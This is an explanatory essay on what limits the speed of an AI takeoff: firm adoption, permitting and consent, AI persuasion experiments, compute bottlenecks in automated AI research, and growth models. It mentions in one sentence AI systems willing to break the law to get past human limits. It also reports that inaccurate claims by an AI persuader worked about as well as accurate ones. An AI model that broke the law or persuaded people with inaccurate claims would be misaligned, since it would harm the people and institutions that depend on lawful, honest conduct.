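Electric motors are the classic case of slow adaptation. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. A cleverer engineer might have thought of the new layout sooner, but owners would still have had reasons to keep using buildings and machines they had already paid for.

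Current figures partly support both sides. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey reported the same month that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of surveyed companies reporting any effect on profits was unchanged at 37 per cent.

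These figures count any firm that uses AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. This makes them a poor measure of how much firms have adapted to it.

Software developers have adopted AI much faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from near zero to about 90 per cent in roughly a year. This is strong evidence that organisations don't always need decades to change. But the company had willing managers and a technology its staff already understood. It still took ten months to approach its target, and AI's estimated effect was 44 per cent in newer projects but a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

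The studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. In a study by He and colleagues, developers gained more as they used AI more, which suggests that people need time to learn, though the researchers couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, soon after its release. These users' gains jumped when a better model came out, rather than growing steadily with practice. If better models cause most of the improvement, organisations could benefit from more intelligence without first spending years on retraining.

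A new firm could also avoid the problem by having AI do nearly all the work from the start. It would have no departments to reorganise or staff to retrain, and it could copy a successful method to every part of the business at once. AI could spread this way even if old firms never changed, because new firms would take their customers. If AI-run firms began with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of it within six years.

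This is one of the better replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it removes the need to persuade reluctant managers. It works best for products that customers can easily try and replace, such as software or translation. A hospital run by AI would still need licences, insurance and patients who trusted it. Laws are also written on the assumption that people are in charge. In Britain, for example, every company must have at least one human director. A person could take that role and approve whatever the AI proposed, but they would have to be willing to accept the legal responsibility. The app-store figures are another reason for caution, since a new supplier can produce far more than before and still find few customers.

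### When the technology exists and agreement does not

Builders have known how to put up blocks of flats for over a century. The Empire State Building went up in about 410 days in 1930 and 1931. In 2022, California's housing department said that San Francisco took an average of 523 days to approve a housing project and another 605 days to issue its building permits.

Suppose a block of flats takes six months to design, 37 months to get through this process and 20 months to build. If AI produced the drawings instantly, the whole project would take 57 months instead of 63. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up construction or the permits.

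Some of the delay in issuing permits comes from officials checking that a building has enough fire exits and won't fall down, and AI can help with that. After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, California made available AI software that checks rebuilding plans against local rules before an official sees them. If mistakes in the plans cause most of the delay, such software could save months.

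More thinking can't settle whether a proposed building should be there. Neighbours may expect more traffic, less light or lower house prices, and they may be right. A better explanation may help if they have misunderstood the plan, but those who understand it and would lose from it need a reason to accept the loss, such as money or a park. A better thinker might find a deal nobody had considered, but only if one exists that everyone who can block the project prefers to the status quo.

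A project is much less likely to go ahead when many people can each block it. Suppose 100 owners all have to agree, and each has a 95 per cent chance of saying yes, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is 0.6 per cent. If brilliant persuasion raised each owner's chance to 99 per cent, the project would still fail nearly two times out of three. Under majority rule, it would almost certainly pass without any extra persuasion. Owners who know their consent is essential may also hold out for more money, however good the original offer was.

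Changing the rules can therefore achieve more than improving the proposals. In 2016, Auckland in New Zealand allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land, after the national parliament set up a special process with limited rights of appeal. The number of new homes permitted each year roughly doubled over the next five years, with no great advance in building technology, though low interest rates and high house prices probably helped too. But changing the rules also required agreement, first from parliament and then from the city council.

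### Whether AI could win the argument

AI might overcome some of this resistance by persuading people. The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

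The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on average compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

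AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and quantity rather than wiser arguments. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached with help from the AI that beat them. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

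The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale, though £1 is a very small sum to give up.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test this.

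Changing a law is also very different from changing one person's answer in a survey. The participants were paid and heard only one side. A politician considering a housing bill hears from developers, residents and party colleagues for months, and may lose her seat over her vote. She could be convinced that the bill is good and still vote against it. Even if she supports it, a committee or a court may stop it.

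Opponents of a proposal can use AI too. A British service called Objector already uses it to find grounds for opposing planning applications and to write the objections. If both sides become equally persuasive, AI may lengthen disputes instead of speeding up agreement. Officials would have more letters to read, and might need AI to summarise them. Persuasive AI would speed up change most where one side had much better systems, or where most people were undecided and nobody was organising against the proposal.

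### Competition between governments

Governments may also loosen their rules because they fear falling behind. If one country allows AI-run factories or faster drug trials and grows much richer or stronger as a result, others will have a strong reason to copy it. Only one country has to go first, so the most cautious government can't stop the rest. This argument is strongest for military technology and for industries that can move abroad.

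Competition puts less pressure on governments to loosen restrictions on activities tied to a particular place. American cities have competed for residents and businesses for decades, and many people have left California because of housing costs. Yet the state waited until 2025 to exempt most new housing in built-up areas from a 1970 environmental review law. Existing homeowners could vote there, but the people who would have gained from more homes often lived elsewhere and couldn't. Much larger gains from AI might overcome such resistance sooner, but rivalry can also lead to new restrictions, as it did when the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China.

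Many of these human limits would not hold back an AI system that was willing to break the law.

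## Whether AI research is limited by thinking or by computing power

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow medicine and manufacturing, because a developer can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. If AI research is limited by thinking, AI could speed up its own progress, and much more capable systems would soon be looking for ways around all the other bottlenecks. But if the limit is computing power, even brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

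### The research loop

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change to how a language model learns. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models, and it may become part of the developer's next big training run. The finished model then helps with the next round of research.

An AI experiment takes cognitive labour to come up with the idea, write the code and interpret the results. It also takes computing power, called experiment compute, to train the trial models that test the idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and about 10 per cent to the final training runs of its products.

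AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if experiments are the bottleneck and an AI researcher's ideas are only as good as those of the best human, a developer should run no copies of it, because the chips would be more useful for experiments. The AI is worth running only once it is better than the best human at predicting which experiments will work.

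The loop also needs data, such as text, problems with known answers and simulated tasks for a model to practise on. In mathematics and coding, AI can make much of its own data. It writes many problems, attempts them and keeps the answers that pass a check, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. This is much harder where nobody can check an answer quickly. AI might therefore become very good at improving software while learning slowly about work that requires experience of the outside world.

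### The compute objection

The objection is that AI research is an experimental science. Researchers can't tell from first principles which ideas will work, so they have to train models to find out. Adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would produce many more ideas but hardly any more tests of them.

The θ formula makes this precise. Take experiment compute and cognitive labour as its two inputs, with equal weight, and set both to 1 today. Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If θ is below zero, labour raised to the power θ shrinks towards zero and the average falls to ½, so the pace of progress approaches (½)^(1/θ), which is the same as 2^(−1/θ). With θ at −0.4, that is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's pace. The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling:

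| θ | Labour up 10-fold | Labour up 1,000-fold | Labour up 100,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, which comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that with a bottleneck this strong, a software takeoff would end before software became even ten times as efficient. The pace of progress wouldn't stay at the ceiling either, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the amount of research stops growing, the pace falls again.

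The ceilings also depend on the assumption of equal weights. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimate that about two-thirds of a frontier developer's research spending goes to compute. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when θ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when θ is −0.2.

### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that the objection is one of the best arguments against a software takeoff, but gives seven reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than the economic estimates suggest.

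The parameter θ is hard to measure and the existing estimates are unreliable, but the real value could be lower than the estimates as well as higher.

Davidson also points out that bottlenecks tend to be weaker in the long run. People take years to change their methods, but he thinks fast AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They might design new methods that quickly, but testing them would require experiments, which would run on the same chips as before. Davidson adds that, in principle, enough AI systems could replace an experiment by reasoning through all its arithmetic. He doesn't think this is practical, and it would use far more computing power than it saved, because the AI systems would also run on chips.

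Like Jones's estimate for research, these estimates have to be extrapolated far beyond their data. The ratio of labour to capital in those data varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a software takeoff would increase cognitive labour by many factors of ten.

The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Their median answer was sixfold. A better researcher chooses better experiments, so she gets more from the same chips. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best researchers may stand out partly because their employers give them more computing power.

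Davidson next questions whether compute is really fixed. Researchers need experiments, and if better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Thinking and experiments would then both grow during a software takeoff. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that a developer can't run more of these without more chips. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, and yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reply to the claim that only the very largest experiments count, but it doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because total experiment compute grew enormously over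 the same ten years.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. With unlimited superintelligent labour, a developer could improve every piece of its software, design better experiments, use smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. He considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and one below thirtyfold fairly implausible. A washing-machine factory has far less scope for such improvements, so figures from manufacturing may overstate the bottleneck in AI. His view rests on conversations with AI researchers, but in the interviews described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle to faster progress. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

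Finally, the formula assumes that research is held back by whichever input is most limited, while Davidson thinks there may be several routes to better AI. Developers might learn from small experiments, collect better data or write better software around existing models, and progress could continue if at least one of these works without much computing power. This is a version of the workaround argument. It fails if every route eventually needs large experiments, or if the routes that don't need them soon run out of improvements.

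Davidson concludes that θ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value within this range matters little until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold, though the table shows a threefold difference in pace after only 1,000-fold growth. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will at some point achieve, within a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute. So although he set out to answer the objection, he still thinks a software takeoff on that scale is less likely than not.

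### Whether small experiments are enough

Even a θ of zero might not be enough to sustain a software takeoff. That also depends on the return to research, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate a return of about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. But these figures come from a period in which the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the remaining third responds to better AI, so the returns fall to about 0.6 and 0.4.

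Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute could reverse this result. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, experiment compute in effect keeps growing and the returns go back above 1. Both arguments therefore depend on how much a developer can learn about its largest models from much smaller ones.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments can miss innovations that help mostly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of language model with and without later innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the model. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. An AI researcher limited to small experiments in 2017 might have seen little reason to adopt the transformer, the design behind today's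 language models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss another interpretation of this history. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. If their supply of chips had stopped growing, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

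Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate θ directly from what four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) bought between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs were strong complements, the companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers to make use of the cheap computing. Instead they shifted their spending towards computing, which suggests that it can substitute for researchers. This version of the calculation gives a θ of about 0.6, which would mean there is no ceiling.

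Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, but counted experiments as large as the biggest training runs instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive over the same period, because the biggest runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. The same shift in spending now looks like companies paying more for something they couldn't do without. Thinking and large experiments come out as almost perfect complements, with θ so far below zero that more thinking would add almost nothing without more of these experiments.

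The two versions use the same purchases and differ only in their assumption about what researchers need to buy. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck. But they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of training compute, and they took that multiple from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This held constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The study shows how much the estimate of θ depends on the size of the experiments, but it is poor evidence for either value.

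### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring the whole loop at once. Their question is whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Yudkowsky's k asked much the same thing, but they break it into three quantities that somebody could measure. The loop sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

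Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. In past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to make AI research about three times as productive, which they calculate requires a gain of at least 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

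The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, but meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate the benefit and their work is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself.

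This conclusion could easily change. The 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, and recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That figure would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent.

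The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at making programs run faster on a chip but no better than people at inventing new kinds of model. If the programs already run at half the speed the chip allows, AI can at most double their speed. After that, progress again depends on inventing new kinds of model, which AI hasn't sped up.

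### Smarter AI and cheaper AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per chip on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli finds that progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 9,000. It then gets a new model that can do every research task, but each copy needs as many chips as before. The company can now do at most ten times as much research as its people could do alone, because it can't run any more copies. Progress slows as new ideas get harder to find. To go further, the company needs AI that needs fewer chips per copy, just as a country of able people needs a growing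 population if each discovery takes more researchers than the last.

In Jones's model of research, making AI more efficient has a limited effect unless AI can also do more of the tasks, because the tasks left to people hold back the total. With Tadepalli's value of θ, about −0.64, AI that can do only half the tasks could never raise research output above about six times what people could do alone, however efficient it became. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be more than 300 times.

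Under his slightly unusual definitions, an AI system that does an automated task better, for example by writing cleaner code for the same cost, counts as more efficient, not more capable. So his result means that letting AI do more kinds of work isn't enough if the work it can do per chip stays the same. Greater intelligence could still help even if prices don't fall.

Tadepalli then estimates how fast capability and efficiency have each improved. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI system completes half the time. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, and capability improves more than three times as fast as the loop requires. Efficiency improves only just fast enough. Each doubling of research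 effort has to make AI at least 2 times as efficient, and he puts the actual gain at about 2.1 times, because the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and in another 37 per cent only efficiency fell short. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of a software takeoff. It depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover published estimates that differ widely. The yearly gain in efficiency is about 9 per cent in one estimate and more than threefold in another. Learning the true yearly gain would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

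Tadepalli's model doesn't address the compute objection, because it leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its chips run only AI researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment. If experiments are a bottleneck, the conditions for a software takeoff are stricter than the ones he found. The model also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it doesn't cover the case where AI does all of it.

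### What AI companies report

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI, thinks experiments are the bottleneck. In a podcast interview summarised in InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), he rejected the argument that automating 50 per cent of AI researchers' work would double the pace of progress, 90 per cent would raise it tenfold and 99 per cent a hundredfold. Those figures follow from Amdahl's law if research consists only of the researchers' work. McGrew said that even in 2024 OpenAI's research was limited by its supply of chips and the networks connecting them, rather than the number of people it had hired.

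He estimated that AI companies now get about 35 per cent of the discoveries they could get from their chips, and that fully automated research might raise this to 90 per cent, a gain of about 2.6 times. He compared this gain to the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's early reasoning models, and expected it to happen only once, since going from 90 to 99 per cent would make little difference. With equal weights on labour and compute, a ceiling of 2.6 corresponds to a θ of about −0.7, far below the range Davidson considers likely.

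McGrew has seen more of this kind of research than most of the people who model it, but the percentages are his own judgement. He also now runs a start-up that automates factories, so he has a commercial interest in the view that physical capacity is the bottleneck. His estimate assumes a limit of about a threefold gain because he measures against the best possible use of today's chips. If better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, that limit rises.

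AI companies report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise this work. To calculate this, the company divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken it over.

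A share of 26 per cent may have only a modest effect on the pace of progress. If Claude did all of that work instantly and nothing else changed, the staff's work would go 1.35 times as fast. If people moved to the remaining tasks and θ were −1, it would go about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures leave out time spent waiting for experiments.

Nearly all the other figures are self-reported too:

| Figure | Source |
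|---|---|
| Claude makes engineers about 4 times as productive | Survey of Anthropic's own staff |
| Engineers merge about 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Anthropic's own count |
| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time | Anthropic's own test |
| The share of research computing spent on running coding AI rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
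| AI makes technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers' own estimates, collected by METR |

People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. Code and computing use are easier to count, but they measure what goes into research better than what comes out. Even if staff really became four times as productive, progress would speed up by much less than fourfold. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and θ is zero, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast.

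Well-informed people disagree about what happens next, though by less than their arguments might suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who raised the compute objection, gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already begun to automate mathematics.

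### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that more modelling of the existing data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. A developer could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how many improvements that worked in small models still work in large ones, the question on which the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's calculation differ. Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, a software takeoff would be less likely, unless AI can produce such data itself.

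Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI systems instead. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would be easy to carry out but would be little help in estimating the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 1.33 times if θ is −1, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.41 times if it is zero. No manager could tell these speed-ups apart, although the ceiling is 2 in the first case and 32 in the second, and the third has none. With a hundred times as many researchers, the speed-ups would be about 2, 6 and 10. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could give one project a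 hundred times as many automated researchers as another and the same budget for experiments.

Outsiders can do some of this work with small models. For the rest they depend on the developers, who have published little of their data on spending, efficiency and how much of their progress comes from AI. Testing whether an improvement still works at the largest scale takes about as much computing power as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

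## How the limits shape takeoff speed

A modern economy depends on AI research, drug trials, factories and planning permits, which move at different speeds. If AI makes some of this work much faster and leaves the rest as slow as before, economic growth depends on how well the fast parts can replace the slow ones.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why work whose productivity grows slowly tends to take up a growing share of an economy. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, while a factory worker makes many times as much in an hour as in Beethoven's time. Rising productivity pushes up factory wages, and concert halls have to pay musicians more too or lose them to other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, applies to nursing,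 teaching and any other service whose productivity hardly grows.

The same process limits growth. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half care for people, and everyone always wants goods and care in the same proportion. If workers who make goods become ten times as productive, most of them can move into care, bringing its share of workers to 91 per cent, and the economy produces 1.8 times as much of both. Even if goods needed no workers, output would only double.

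People can sometimes avoid cost disease by buying a substitute. A quartet that once played to a few hundred people can now reach millions through recordings, but nobody has found an equally good substitute for a nurse.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. (Benjamin Jones also built the model of research with a θ of −1.) They treated AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over more and more tasks. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2019 paper found that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

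### How strong the weak links are

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". They set θ at about −2.3, which implies a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones assumed for research. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, and with that θ, making everything it now does infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI made half of all labour, which accounts for a third of the economy, infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth.

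Like Amdahl's law, this calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining human jobs. If they did, and doubled the labour in those jobs, the gain in the larger example would be about 48 per cent. The software figure also covers only what software does today, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of AI that can take over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that past growth came mainly from machines taking over tasks from people. They had ChatGPT list important tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each period. By this measure, the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. In their model, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks. Machines improved at a typical task at least 3.6 percentage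 points a year faster than people did, so the economy gained most by moving work from people to machines.

Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that automation drove growth therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates.

They then project the model forward in two versions. In one, machines keep improving as they have across US business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry:

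| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after more than 75 years | Growth explodes before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

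"Explodes" here means that income becomes infinite in the equations. In practice, some limit outside the model would prevent this. In the version based on US business, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything, so people in that world could not use growth figures from those years to predict which will happen.

The model also covers a middle case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if a number that works like Yudkowsky's k is above 1. This number is about 2 in the computer version and 0.95 in the business version, where growth would very slowly approach 19 per cent a year. At 0.90, growth would approach only 9 per cent. These long-run forecasts deserve little confidence because they are so sensitive to one uncertain number.

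*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Charles Jones allows. The model can't show which forecast is right, since both versions take the pace of improvement from history. Applying the computer industry's record to the whole economy is generous by past standards, but past computers couldn't learn new jobs by themselves. A machine that could might take over tasks faster than either version assumes.

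### The double bottleneck

Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back research within each field, and slow fields hold back the economy that combines their results.

Suppose that productivity grows by 2 per cent a year everywhere until AI arrives. AI then raises that rate to 20 per cent in half of the economy, but only to 3 per cent in the other half, where research depends on slow experiments. If people want the products of both halves in fixed proportions, total output grows by about 11 per cent in the first year but by less than 4 per cent in the twentieth. By then, more than 95 per cent of workers are in the slow half, and growth keeps falling towards 3 per cent.

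Jones concludes that AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields to accelerate the whole economy tenfold. He thinks health works similarly. People depend on many organs, so a cure for heart disease adds less to their lives if cancer and dementia remain.

### If machines could do every task

Baumol's problem disappears if no essential work stays slow. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines could do everything, including building and repairing machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much.

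Automation alone would not make growth explosive. That would also take heavy reinvestment, better machines or both. Suppose an economy's machines are worth two and a half years of output, 5 per cent of them wear out each year, and 20 per cent of output goes into new ones. The stock of machines then grows by 20/2.5 − 5, or 3 per cent a year. If the economy reinvested 60 per cent of its output, the stock would grow by 19 per cent a year. If research also made the machines twice as productive, growth would rise to 43 per cent a year, and further improvements would keep raising it.

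Economists often define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in about 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) finds that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth, including models with delays in investment. It also reports that in 2021 Tom Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 per cent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that AI can do nearly everything people do.

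*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result with less automation. In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether automation would spread fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

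Scarce natural resources could still end the explosion. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that automating research can make growth accelerate without limit in their model. But they think inputs in fixed supply will probably limit both production and research eventually.

The long-run dispute is about whether any essential task stays slow, but growth over the next few decades depends more on how much work stays slow. Suppose that tasks making up 5 per cent of today's costs always need people, while everything else becomes free. With Jones and Tonetti's θ, output would rise about 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs. Labour now earns roughly 60 per cent of income, so if everyone moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have about 12 times as many workers. Output would then rise about 43-fold, and it could grow by 30 per cent a year for 14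 years before reaching that ceiling. A permanent bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out a long period of explosive growth, although people's skills may not suit the remaining tasks, which would lower the ceiling.

### An illustrative calculation with three clocks

Growth models usually represent the whole economy with one or two equations, which makes it hard to see where the time goes. This illustration, which is not a forecast, uses three separate clocks:

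- Algorithms: AI software becomes twice as efficient every two months, and a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings.
- Laboratory tests: the improved AI then designs a general-purpose robot, which needs 12 rounds of physical tests, one after another, at two months each.
- Industry: an industry run by these robots starts at 0.1 per cent of today's world output and doubles every year. After ten doublings, it produces about as much as the whole world does now.

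The table shows how many years after the start each milestone arrives if one clock runs four times faster or slower:

| Change | Software 1,000 times as efficient | Robot passes its tests | Robot industry matches today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Algorithms double every two weeks | 0.4 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| Algorithms double every eight months | 6.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| Each test takes two weeks | 1.7 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
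| Each test takes eight months | 1.7 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Industry doubles every three months | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Industry doubles every four years | 1.7 | 3.7 | 43.7 |

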